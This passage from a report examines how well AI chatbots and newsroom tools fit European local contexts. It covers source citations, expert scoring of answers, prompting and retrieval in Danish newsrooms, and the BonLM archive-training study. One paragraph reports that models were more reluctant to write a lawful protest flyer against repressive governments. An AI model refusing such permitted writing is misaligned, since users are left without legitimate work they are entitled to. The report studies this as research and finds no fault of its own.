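Citations of Russian state media are a separate concern. In the Hungarian sample, the news agency TASS was among DeepSeek's three most-cited sources, but its 1.6% share was only about six citations. American assistants may have a similar problem. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) described one case in July, and Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported research by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders in September. A product designed for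 the whole world may not apply European sanctions on these outlets. That would be a regional mismatch, but it would not give Europeans an American view of events.

### Hospitals in Romania and secularism in France

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts judge the quality of chatbots' answers, which a source list does not show. The researchers tested eight chatbots during 2025 on sensitive subjects in 15 countries, four of them European, using short, neutral questions in English and local languages. One group of specialists wrote a reference paragraph on each subject, and a second group scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

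| Country | Subjects | What the experts found |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The National Health Service, immigration | Highest scores of all 15 countries for neutrality (4.69) and tone (4.56); little on the abandoned plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda |
| Spain | Hate crimes, political corruption | High scores for neutrality (4.38) and balance (3.94) |
| France | Secularism, political extremism | Low score for balance (3.50); laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 often missing |
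| Romania | Healthcare, drug use | Accuracy among the lower scores (3.75 to 3.81); hospital fires and corruption cases largely missing |

The Romanian answers show thin local knowledge. The chatbots correctly described low spending, staff who leave to work abroad and informal payments to doctors, all of which international reports cover. They left out the fires, the infection scandals and the patients who have to bring their own supplies, which Romanians read about in the news. A foreign journalist could use such an answer to write an accurate background paragraph and still not understand why Romanians distrust their hospitals.

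Dragomir and colleagues link the differences between countries to the amount of available material, especially in English. Egypt's results support this explanation. It tied with Brazil for the highest accuracy score, and the chatbots wrote about the persecution of gay Egyptians in detail, probably because human rights groups have documented it for decades. Egypt also scored above France, so the chatbots were not simply more accurate about rich Western countries. But a shortage of material can't explain the French result, since few subjects in European politics have received more coverage than the headscarf.

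The scores are also less precise than they look. Each country's average appears to rest on 16 marks, one for each of the eight chatbots on two subjects. On that basis, France's total for balance was only seven points below Spain's, out of a possible 80. Different experts marked different countries, and some subjects were harder than others. Describing how the National Health Service is funded is easier than giving a balanced account of extremism in one paragraph. The comments on what the answers left out are more useful than the ranking, although any short answer has to leave something out.

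### Presidents, protests and the press

A model could also favour the country where its developer is based. *Do language models favor their home countries?* tested this in March 2025 by having models from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, foreign relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. Both American companies' models therefore rated the French president above the sitting American one, and Mistral's model didn't rate Macron any higher than its foreign competitors did. Only DeepSeek's model somewhat favoured its home country's leader. It rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially when the question was in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

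These ratings don't show a patriotic American slant, but they could reflect the opinions of the English-language press, which supplied much of the models' training text about all six leaders. The researchers suggest that training text influenced the ratings and that deliberate rules also shaped DeepSeek's, but their test can't separate the two effects.

Research from 2025 also found that models understate press freedom. This would be an American slant only if they understated it less for the United States than for comparable countries. If they understate it equally everywhere, the cause may be that attacks on journalists get more news coverage than uneventful years.

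In a March 2026 test, the Oversight Board asked models for yes-or-no opinions about governments, as well as for flyers and poems. The models were more likely to answer that people should support the government in the group of countries with permissive speech laws (Britain, the United States, Chile, Japan and Taiwan). They were more likely to advise against protesting in the group with restrictive laws (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey). They usually cited democratic values when explaining why people should support a government, and the danger to the protester when advising against protest.

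The division follows how freely people may criticise their rulers, and three of the five permissive countries are outside Europe and North America. The models' opinions are not evidence of sympathy for authoritarian rule, because warning someone about arrest is different from defending the government that would arrest them. The models also don't seem to protect American leaders, since some of them wrote the flyer against Trump.

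The models' greater reluctance to criticise repressive governments matters more to European users than these opinions. Someone in Berlin can legally print a flyer for a demonstration against the Turkish government, but a model may refuse to write it. The Board sent all its requests in English and directly to the models, not through the chatbot apps, so the refusal rate could be quite different for someone who asks ChatGPT in German or Turkish.

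## Instructions, style guides and local source material

A newsroom that rents a model cannot change how the developer trained it, but can control much of the prompt, such as instructions, a style guide, sample articles or passages from the archive. This material influences the draft only while it is in the prompt, because it does not change the model's parameters.

### A Danish tax story

Suppose a reporter at a Danish daily asks a model for a short guide to the annual tax assessment, and the draft has one fault of each kind. It gives the deadline for corrections as 15 April, the American filing date, but most Danish employees have until 1 May. Its rate for the commuting allowance is two years old. It uses the phrase *indgive dine skatter*, a literal translation of "file your taxes", although Danes mostly just check a statement that the tax agency has already filled in. It treats tax throughout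 as money to recover from the state. It gives no source for any amount, which breaks a house rule.

The easiest measure is to name both the country and the audience in the system prompt, such as "Write for people who live in Denmark, and apply Danish law." If the prompt names only the country, the model may write as if it were explaining Denmark to foreigners.

A newsroom can give the model its style guide and a few published articles of the type it wants. The articles provide a pattern to continue, so they probably do more for tone than an instruction to "be sober". But the model may also copy outdated figures from them.

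The third measure is *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software cuts the archive into passages and converts each into a list of numbers $d_i$ that represents its meaning. It does the same with the reporter's request, $q$, and ranks the passages by

$$\text{sim}(q, d_i) = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\|q\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

It then puts the closest few articles into the prompt, with an instruction to take facts only from them. The formula doesn't rank newer articles higher, so the newsroom also has to filter by date. Otherwise the draft may contain an outdated Danish allowance, even if it is properly sourced.

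Finally, an editor reads the draft. The table gives the likely effect of each measure on its own, based on how the measure works rather than on testing.

| Fault in the draft | Country and audience named | Style guide and samples | Archive passages | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American deadline (assumed facts) | Usually corrects it | Only if a sample has the date | Corrects it | Likely to notice |
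| Old allowance rate (local knowledge) | No effect | May add another old rate | Corrects it if the passage is recent | Only by looking it up |
| "File your taxes" (language) | Little effect | Helps | Helps a little | Likely to notice |
| Tax as money to claw back (values) | Unpredictable | Helps if the paper has written down its line | May bring in the angle of older articles | May share the assumption |
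| No source for amounts (professional norms) | No effect | Corrects it | Makes a source available | Likely to notice |

### What naming the country does

Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, studied the first measure most closely. They asked models for such things as names and cultural facts in several languages. In one condition only the language hinted at the country, and in the other the prompt stated it. They call the difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap:

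$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{country stated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{language only}}$$

Stating the country improved the answers, so the models had local knowledge that the language alone did not bring out. This helps newsrooms, because adding a missing line to a prompt is much easier than fixing missing training text. However, LocQA still found some American answers when its prompts named the country.

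As a side effect, answers became less varied and more stereotyped. If a features editor asks for twenty ideas about "life in Denmark", naming the country may lead the model to repeat bicycles, candles and *hygge*. This matters little for a tax deadline, which has one right answer, but more for headlines, interview questions and values. On values, Tao's country prompts moved GPT-4o's answers away from those of real Finns and Swiss.

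Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get local answers without the stereotypes by shifting the model's internal activity with the same kind of vector that Han and colleagues later used on Gemma 3. One vector worked across all the non-English languages tested, which suggests that the models have something like a general setting for answering locally, separate from the information they hold about each place.

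Veselovsky and colleagues report that a steered model was less accurate than one told the country, but that its answers were more varied, less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. As a hypothetical example, if accuracy is 60% with the language alone and 80% with the country stated, a steered model that reaches 72% has closed three fifths of the gap.

Few newsrooms can use this method because it requires access to the model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give customers that access, so a publisher would have to run an open model itself. A newsroom can limit the stereotypes more crudely by stating the country only where a fact depends on it and leaving it out of requests for ideas.

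### Magna

JP/Politikens, one of Denmark's largest media groups, has combined most of these measures in a tool called Magna. The group publishes the tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* and two broadsheets, *Politiken* and *Jyllands-Posten*, so a single "Danish" voice would not suit all three.

Magna grew out of Platform Intelligence in News (PIN), a research project that began at *Ekstra Bladet* in October 2020 and ended in June 2024. About 17 people from the publisher and three Danish universities worked on it, and the state-owned Innovation Fund Denmark partly funded it. Lindskow and Johnsen (2024) write in *JP/Politikens Hus tilgang til redaktionel og kommerciel anvendelse af generativ AI* that one of the project's three goals was AI that fitted the group's values and did not depend on the technology giants.

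*Ekstra Bladet* got its first generative tools in autumn 2023. They summarised live blogs, turned raw notes into drafts and wrote text based on articles retrieved from the archive. In February 2024 the group set up a shared AI unit, and on 1 March it gave all employees Magna Basic, a chat tool similar to ChatGPT. By August, a quarter of them were using it every week, according to Lindskow and Johnsen.

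Magna Custom connects the chat tool to the newsrooms' own data and adds buttons for common tasks. Gupta (2024), in *How JP/Politikens leveraged early AI expertise to build centralised news products*, reports that Kasper Lindskow, the group's head of AI, wanted to reach the 70–80% of journalists who might not be ready to write their own prompts. Buttons also help with regional fit, because developers can build the country, style rules and sources into each one, so reporters on deadline don't have to remember to add them.

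Each prompt combined a definition of the task, a style and language guide for the particular paper, and outside source material. The text still drifted towards what Lindskow called the median. In July 2024 he thought further work on the prompts would bring little improvement.

Lindskow was somewhat more optimistic in a later interview, Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*. The interview is undated but probably from the end of 2024 or shortly after, because it describes generative AI as two years old and mentions PIN's final report, which came out on 18 November 2024, according to Kruse (2024), a doctoral researcher on the project. Lindskow said that factual errors were not the core challenge if a newsroom grounds the model strictly in sources and prompts it strictly. Tone, perspective and the angle a particular paper would take were harder. The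 team had come "quite far" with these, but they still needed the most work, and the drafts were not meant to be publishable without editing.

This is the judgement of the person in charge of the tool and isn't backed by error counts, though he had little reason to exaggerate the tool's weaknesses. It also fits Wan and colleagues' finding that, in invented interviews, guidelines changed a model's perspective and extra background passages did not. Retrieval can give the model the right tax rate, but not the reason *Ekstra Bladet* would open with an angry taxpayer and *Jyllands-Posten* with the finance minister.

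But Lindskow complained that the drafts were generic, not that they were American. A local paper in Ohio would presumably have the same trouble getting a model to match its style. Magna is therefore good evidence of a mismatch with a publication's professional norms, but weak evidence that the model's American origin causes it.

The group had an easier time with its recommender system, which chooses articles for each reader, because it could turn values into fixed rules, such as never recommending stories about violent crime. Software can enforce a rule like that, but no comparable rule exists for the angle of a paragraph.

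Magna had gained a function for asking questions about documents by 2025, according to Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* (2025), and *Politiken* was still using it a year later, according to Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026). An undated article from Copenhagen Business School, one of PIN's partners, *Danish media take control of AI through the PIN project*, quotes Lindskow as saying that Magna helps draft outlines in the newspaper's characteristic tone and style. The group does not appear to have published any measure of how often drafts match that tone and style, or how much journalists rewrite them.

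### Checking a draft instead of writing one

The British publisher dmg media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, uses its style guide at a later stage. WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026) describes the company's Mail iQ suite, in which one AI agent assigns tasks to several specialised ones. One of these compares a journalist's draft with the internal style guide and suggests edits. Another proposes search headlines, tags and web addresses.

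This order helps regional fit because the journalist has already chosen the facts, the angle and the country, leaving the model fewer gaps to fill with its own assumptions. The model can still suggest an unidiomatic phrase, but the writer sees each suggestion beside the original wording. Magna offers this too, and Lindskow expected its most used functions to be correction, shortening and adaptation to a paper's writing guidelines.

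*Le Monde* has published an English edition since 2022, and in 2025 its editors put their detailed translation style book into ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*. Because OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the page is better evidence that *Le Monde* uses this method than that the method works.

Two Norwegian papers, *Stavanger Aftenblad* and *iTromsø*, start from local documents instead of a house style. Their tool, Djinn, searches public records for possible stories and summarises them in simple language. Journalists then verify the summaries, add context and rate the tool's choice of stories with a thumbs up or down. *iTromsø*'s Rune Ytreberg told the 2025 summit that the tool had cut the daily search from two hours to ten minutes. A general model is likely to contain little information from municipal records, so the tool could add a lot of local knowledge. But a reporter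 who no longer reads the records is less likely to notice what a summary left out.

### Cost and the supplier

Naming the country in the prompt costs almost nothing. A 10,000-word style guide in Danish might come to 15,000 or 20,000 tokens, and the newsroom has to send it with every request, although suppliers often charge less for repeated text. Staff cost far more. JP/Politikens' AI unit had 15 people in August 2024 and 17 when *From user needs to digital innovation* (Radcliffe, 2026) described it, though they also work on recommendations and metadata. When interviewed, Lindskow had found no strong business effect from generative AI, but he said the group hadn't yet looked for one.

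A local paper can't afford such a unit, but it can write a one-page prompt and paste in three good articles. That should provide much of the same benefit in correcting the facts a model assumes and getting it to follow house rules. Archive search takes more work, and Lindskow warned that newsroom prototypes tend to be abandoned when nobody plans for their upkeep.

All these measures leave the newsroom dependent on whoever supplies the model. The business school's article describes JP/Politikens' papers as independent of Silicon Valley's technologies. That claim is more plausible for the recommender system, which the group developed itself, than for Magna. In the Reuters Institute interview, Lindskow called dependence on the tech giants an issue for language technology and said publishers can't build some of the largest models themselves.

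The group requires suppliers of Magna's technology to process data in the EU and not to train on its content, and it keeps the usage logs for its own research. These conditions protect the archive but give the group no say over the model's values or its next version. A prompt that produces good *Politiken* prose this year may need rewriting when the supplier replaces the model.

JP/Politikens also blocks AI companies' crawlers as far as it can, because it believes the companies trained models on its journalism without permission. It has good commercial reasons for blocking them, but if many Danish publishers do the same, future models will learn less about Denmark from the press, and retrieval within each publisher's own tools will matter more.

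### What an editor is likely to miss

Nearly every publisher names human review as the final safeguard. The Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA checks all content for substance, style and logic, and holds a person responsible for any error (Jost, 2026, *Tool, Not Replacement*). A draft can pass all three checks and still fit the local context badly. For example, an article about a Danish strike might treat it as a quarrel between one company and its staff when the dispute is over a collective agreement for the whole industry. Each sentence could be accurate, and the prose and argument sound, so the editor would have to notice that a paragraph about the agreement was missing.

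Editors do better with small, specific outputs because these are easier to check. Someone can look up a definition in a minute, but no reference work can confirm that a story's angle is right. The Norwegian tabloid *VG* has a tool called Buddy Reader that explains difficult words, among other things. Journalists must check those explanations before publication. The tool handles about 400 queries a week, according to OpenAI Academy, a training site run by the supplier.

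More reviewers help only if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of American assumptions. If their misses are independent, 4% get through, but if both miss the same ones, 20% do. Shared misses are a weakness in the plan that the Belgian-Dutch publisher Mediahuis presented in February 2026. Press Gazette's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out first-line news reporting* describes agents that write, edit and check a story for legal and factual problems before a human reviews and publishes it. If the agents run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text, the later ones may accept an assumption that the first one made. The human is then likely to read the article less suspiciously because it is polished and has passed several checks.

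No newsroom appears to have published a test of whether its editors catch American assumptions, though such a test would be easy to run. A publisher could plant known examples in ordinary drafts and count how many its subeditors catch. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Indian writers in the Cornell experiment often changed the suggestions they had accepted, yet their essays still became more like those of American writers.

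An editor can also intervene before the model writes. At Projekt Y, a Danish outlet that launched in October 2026 with AI-written news, editors first choose the material and the angle. They then read the draft and either ask for a new version or rewrite it themselves, as editor-in-chief Michael Dyrby explains in Politiken's *Dansk medie med nyheder skrevet af kunstig intelligens lanceres tirsdag*. The model therefore doesn't have to choose the angle, which is the decision Lindskow found hardest. This works only as far as the editor can put the angle into words, and experienced journalists choose many angles by habit.

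## Further training on newspaper archives and local data

Unlike a style guide or a retrieved article, further training changes the model's parameters, so the model can draw on what it learns from an archive for every request. In the most detailed test of this on journalism, *Reading the News* (August 2026), Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann continued the pre-training of two small models on the archive of Bonnier News, the Swedish publisher of *Dagens Nyheter*, *Expressen* and many local papers. Borggren works for both Bonnier News and Linköping University, and the company intends to use the resulting model, BonLM, in its editorial tools.

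### Cleaning 35 years of articles

The archive contained 21.7 million articles published between 1991 and 2026. Many older articles had picked up stray links and code when the publisher changed systems. The publisher's newspapers also often ran each other's stories. The researchers removed code, advertisements, bylines and reader notices, but kept fact boxes and tables. They dropped articles of fewer than 20 words and any that a language detector did not confidently identify as Swedish.

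To find duplicates, the researchers used a program that shortlists pairs of similar articles and counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They treated two articles as duplicates if the edits came to less than about a fifth of the text. They then linked these pairs into groups and kept only the longest article in each. This left 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens, which is a lot for one publisher but only about a ninth of the Swedish text that NVIDIA listed for its Nemotron model.

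The largest category the researchers excluded was articles that software generated from data, such as sports results, property sales and weather forecasts. They also removed press releases, public records, birthday greetings and obituaries. This probably improved the prose the model learned from and kept some private information out of the training data. But these items contain some of the most local facts a newspaper prints, so the model may know less about a small town than the size of the archive suggests.

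### Six editorial tasks

No suitable test of Swedish journalism existed, so Borggren and colleagues made one, called BonEval, from the publisher's own material.

| Task | What the model has to do | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Write a headline for an article | 8,192 |
| Lead | Write the opening paragraph | 8,192 |
| Summary | Summarise the article in bullet points | 100 |
| Topic | Choose one of 19 subjects | 8,192 |
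| Entity | List the people, places and organisations central to the article | 8,192 |
| Quiz | Answer general-knowledge questions with four options | 11,960 |

The first three tasks are scored by how closely the model's text resembles what the journalist wrote. If $P$ is the share of the model's short character and word sequences that also occur in the journalist's version, and $R$ is the share of the journalist's sequences that occur in the model's, the score is

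$$F = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

The formula weights $R$ much more heavily than $P$, so it is lenient towards long answers. The Topic and Quiz scores are correlations, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. A Quiz score of 60 means about 70% of the answers were right. The Entity score balances missed names against wrong ones. BonEval's overall result is the plain average of all six scores, which is crude because their scales differ.

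The test articles date from 2022 or later, and the researchers removed them from the training data. Every model's prompt included a few worked examples before each task. BonLM's advantage is therefore in addition to what a newsroom could gain by pasting three sample articles into a prompt.

### Forgetting and experience replay

A model stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training on new text can overwrite old knowledge and skills. Researchers call this *forgetting*. Training a model to predict the next word in Swedish news does nothing to preserve its ability to write code or sort articles into categories.

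*Experience replay* reduces forgetting by adding text similar to the model's original training data. The French company Mistral has not disclosed the pre-training data for the Ministral 3 models that Bonnier used, so the researchers took computer code, English text and general Swedish text from an open collection. Each kind of text made up 10% of the tokens in any mixture that included it. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter (3B) version on eight mixtures, for about as long as one pass through the news archive would take.

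| Training text | Average on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.73 |
| News only | 36.98 |
| News and code | 39.99 |
| News and English | 40.01 |
| News and other Swedish | 40.06 |
| News, code and English | 40.01 |
| News, English and other Swedish | 39.02 |
| News, code and other Swedish | 41.34 |
| News and all three | 41.48 |

Training on news alone made the model worse on average, but it learned a good deal about Sweden. Its Quiz score rose from 51 to 60, while its Topic score fell from 70 to 52 and its Entity score from 30 to 24. Adding all three kinds of replay brought Topic back to 70 and preserved nearly all of the Quiz gain.

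The smaller differences in the table mean little. News with both English and other Swedish scored lower than news with either one, which is hard to explain except by chance, and the researchers appear to have trained each mixture only once. The 4.5-point gap between news alone and the full mixture is more convincing. A publisher that trains a model only on its own archive could end up with a worse model than it started with.

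### LoRA and the instruct vector

Another way to limit forgetting is to restrict how far training can move the model. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 256, which the researchers used, the two thin matrices together have 2.1 million. In the 3B model, full training changed the parameters by 18% of their original size on average, and LoRA changed them by 8%. The BonEval averages were nearly the same, at 41.48 for full training and 41.32 for LoRA.

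Continued pre-training produces a base model, which would normally be instruction-tuned next. But few good instruction examples exist in Swedish, and machine-translated ones can harm the model. In Kunz's study of idiomatic Swedish, tuning on machine-translated examples removed most of a model's preference for natural phrasing.

The researchers avoided the problem with an *instruct vector*. Mistral publishes both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model, and the difference between their weights represents what the tuning changed. Adding that difference to the news-trained model gives

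$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.62 in the instruction-tuned one and 0.45 after training on news. The new weight is then 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57. This takes simple arithmetic and no training, but it works only if the two sets of changes don't interfere with each other.

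The vector raised the 3B model's average to 42.27 when used with LoRA, but lowered the average to 39.07 when used with full training, mostly because the Topic score fell from 70 to 55. Borggren and colleagues suggest that LoRA worked better because it kept the model closer to the one Mistral had tuned. They cannot fully explain why the vector failed with full training, since earlier studies found that it helped other models.

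### Results for the larger model

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model (8B) on the full mixture for the equivalent of about four passes through the archive. They tested it on BonEval and on the Sweden-related questions that Kunz had written for an earlier study.

| Test | Mistral's base model | Mistral's instruction-tuned model | BonLM with LoRA | BonLM with LoRA and instruct vector |
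|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 18.35 | 29.28 | 21.29 | 29.76 |
| Lead | 25.79 | 32.03 | 31.07 | 35.01 |
| Summary | 42.49 | 46.27 | 44.35 | 49.88 |
| Topic | 72.84 | 71.93 | 68.93 | 70.54 |
| Entity | 29.97 | 23.20 | 29.81 | 23.99 |
| Quiz | 60.12 | 57.76 | 71.36 | 66.95 |
| **Average of the six** | 41.59 | 43.41 | 44.47 | 46.02 |
| Swedish facts | 20.62 | 25.21 | 42.24 | 38.56 |

Newsrooms need a model that can follow requests. Of the two that can, BonLM with the instruct vector scored 46.02 and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 43.41. Nearly 60% of that 2.6-point gap comes from the quiz. BonLM was also about three points better at both leads and summaries, but its advantage on headlines is within the margin of error. Training did not improve classification. The researchers suspect that there is no specifically journalistic way to sort articles or pick out names, so a model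 can learn little about either task from an archive.

The headline scores also depend heavily on the formula. The study reports them at two weightings of $P$ and $R$, from which rough values of each can be calculated. For Mistral's instruction-tuned model, $R$ is about 34% and $P$ only 13%, so its headlines must be much longer than the printed ones. For BonLM, $R$ is about 32% and $P$ about 18%. By this estimate, BonLM's headlines are closer to newspaper length, which editors would notice but which is largely hidden in the score.

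The most striking result is the rise from 20.62 to 42.24 on Swedish facts. These scores are corrected for guessing, so they are not percentages of correct answers or comparable with the results from Kunz's original test. If each question has four options, as in the quiz, the share of correct answers rose from about 40% to 57%. AI Sweden's Llama, which was further trained on broader Scandinavian text, scored only 23.54. The test suits a newspaper archive particularly well because it covers big sports events and public figures who hosted a radio programme. The higher score does not show that the model learned as much about municipal budgets or hospital queues.

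Adding the instruct vector lowered the score for Swedish facts by nearly four points and the quiz score by more than four. Han and colleagues similarly found that tuning made Gemma's answers less local. To get a better writing assistant in a single model, Bonnier has to give up some knowledge of Sweden.

The gains partly carried over to another publisher, Schibsted. On summaries from its newspaper *Aftonbladet*, BonLM scored 47.18 and Mistral's instruction-tuned model scored 45.10. On search headlines from *Svenska Dagbladet*, another Schibsted newspaper, the two models scored about the same.

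### Lower scores on general Swedish tests

Borggren and colleagues also ran seven Swedish tests from EuroEval, a collection of benchmarks for European languages. The table again compares the two models that can follow requests.

| Test | Where the questions come from | Mistral's instruction-tuned model | BonLM with LoRA and instruct vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | A model translated them from English | 56.22 | 47.18 |
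| Common sense | A model translated them from English | 57.27 | 52.06 |
| Reading comprehension | A model wrote them | 74.28 | 70.05 |
| Correct or faulty sentences | Swedish text | 50.62 | 54.24 |
| Names in text | Swedish text | 60.51 | 62.27 |
| Positive or negative opinion | Swedish text | 77.53 | 78.27 |
| News summaries | Swedish text | 35.31 | 36.27 |

BonLM did worse on all three tests that a model had translated or written, and better on the four from Swedish sources. Its average fell from 58.82 to 57.19. The researchers suggest that the model may have lost general abilities or that those three tests may not measure Swedish well. Some of the loss is probably real, because awkward Swedish is unlikely to explain a nine-point drop in general knowledge. The questions cover subjects like biology and law, and their content survives translation. The gain on news summaries is also weaker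 evidence, because that test partly overlaps with the training data.

Full training hurt performance far more than LoRA did. Without the instruct vector, the base model's EuroEval average fell from 58.73 to 45.86 after full training and to 57.39 after LoRA. All the tests were in Swedish, so the study didn't measure how much English the model lost. That matters for a foreign desk, which works from English sources every day.

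### A French starting point and no human judges

The Bonnier study is good evidence that an archive can teach a small model about Sweden and improve its leads and summaries. It provides no evidence about American bias, because the starting model was French and the researchers tested neither the US default nor values. Nobody appears to have given BonLM and its base model a Swedish version of LocQA and the ten questions that Tao and colleagues used, which would show whether training on news changed the answers.

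The study also has no results for the largest American models, which most newsrooms would use instead. An 8B model is very small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.5 supplied mostly acceptable local people and institutions for the adapted sentences in *Cultivar*, so a frontier model might well beat BonLM on the quiz without any extra training. The researchers did not compare training with retrieval either, which can supply this year's tax rates. BonLM has no information from after the last article in its training set, and the archive also contains 35 years of outdated rates.

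No journalist judged the output. The score measures similarity to the one headline the newspaper printed, so an equally good headline in different words scores badly, and a fluent summary with one false claim can score well. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot make firm claims about practical usefulness, and they plan to design tests with journalists.

House style is also untested. The training set pools a tabloid with a financial daily and dozens of local papers, and the prompts do not say which publication a headline is for. According to Lindskow, the hardest problem for JP/Politikens was getting drafts to sound like one particular paper. A model trained on a whole company's archive may only learn to sound like Swedish newspapers in general. It may also have learned from thousands of court reports to withhold suspects' names, but none of the six tasks tests this.

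The computing was cheap for a large publisher. The experiments took 6,500 hours on modern graphics processors, which would cost perhaps $20,000 at cloud prices of about $3 an hour. The archive and the staff to clean it are harder to get, and few local papers could assemble 14.6 million articles. Bonnier cannot share its model, data or code for business and legal reasons, so other publishers have to repeat the work and outsiders cannot check the results.

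### SnakModel and apparent forgetting

Danish researchers had already shown that some forgetting is reversible. In *Lessons Learned from Training an Open Danish Large Language Model*, Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) describe how they made SnakModel, the model that Danes preferred in *DaKultur*, by training Llama 2 7B without replay on 13.6 billion words of Danish web pages, news, parliamentary debates and subtitles. Two attempts failed when training became unstable, and the successful run took 93 days on four graphics processors.

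Within the first 2,000 of 12,500 training steps, the model's question-answering score fell from about 62 to 20. It had started to continue the questions instead of answering them. Instruction tuning brought the score back to 65, so the ability had not disappeared. The same may be true of some Swedish facts that AI Sweden's Llama lost in Kunz's test, because its instruction tuning also differed from the original Llama's.

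SnakModel, a version of Llama with further Danish training, scored 71.9 on the Danish citizenship test, compared with 57.1 for the original Llama. Mistral 7B, a model of the same size released before SnakModel's training began, scored 71.6 without extra Danish training. Two versions of Mistral 7B with further Danish training scored 78 and 86, so local text still helped. But a better general model can close the gap, so a publisher has to repeat the training on each new model to keep its advantage.

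### Training on survey answers

Training on an archive might shift a model's values as a side effect, but some researchers have tried to train values directly, usually late in a model's development, when it has seen most of its text. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often too late, because late training and prompts can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content, anything from festivals to political preferences. The model found such content in 65% of pre-training documents, 12% of instruction examples, 18% of preference data and 0.8% of reasoning examples.

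These figures make the decline look larger than it is. The researchers tagged whole documents for pre-training but only the user's request for the later stages, and a long document is more likely to contain a cultural reference, such as a mention of a festival. Mathematics also makes up 42% of the instruction examples and 89% of the reasoning examples. But even in the humanities and arts, the share tagged as cultural fell from 88% in pre-training to 49% in instruction examples and 26% in reasoning examples. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, so the general trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

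A survey such as the World Values Survey looks like an obvious source of extra material. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, used its questions and answers to train a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an *adapter*, for each of ten cultures, including German and Greek. They then tested every adapter on texts from every culture, asking whether each text was offensive. If the adapters had learned distinct values, the Greek one should do best on the Greek texts. The researchers measured this as

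$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where $M_{j,i}$ is the score of the adapter for culture $j$ on texts from culture $i$. If the Greek adapter scores 30 on Greek texts and the Korean one scores 40, which is the best result, Greece contributes 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that every adapter does best on its own culture.

| Training material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
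|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and everyday situations | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Llama adapters trained only on survey answers often did no better on their own culture than on others. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data can flatten the differences between cultures. A 1-to-4 rating of the importance of family, for example, gives a model little information about how people behave at a family dinner. Short descriptions of everyday situations, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering, helped all three models. Wikipedia articles helped only Llama, and adding them to the survey answers and situation descriptions undid the improvement. The researchers also conclude that narratives make adapters more distinct, but these results support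 that only for the situation descriptions.

The researchers also used MMLU to test whether value training damages factual knowledge. Llama's average fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after training on the survey. This could be a real loss, but the other MMLU results are too erratic to say so with much confidence. Training on everyday situations alone cut the score to 19.6, while combining them with the survey raised it to 50.4. Llama is unlikely to have lost more than half of its biology knowledge and then regained it from survey data. The researchers attribute some of the drops to models that no longer followed the instructions, so the scores partly reflect whether the models answered in a usable form.

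*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) replaces surveys with simulated conversations in which models play people in social situations. Training on these conversations and the speakers' intentions improved value alignment in several models. But because models write the conversations, the training data could contain stereotypes.

### One group's gain and another's loss

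Training that moves a model towards one group can move it away from another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three open models one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", with answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 groups, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The groups came from the United States, China and Slovakia. Slovakia was a proxy for Poland because the survey's latest round had no Polish data.

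The measure of misfit was the Wasserstein distance, which Kang and colleagues also used for journalists' answers. Here it is the average number of steps on the scale that a model's answers would have to move to match people's. Bielik, a Polish model, fitted five American groups worst. When it answered as the men in the example, 90% of its answers were 5, but 37% of the real men chose 10.

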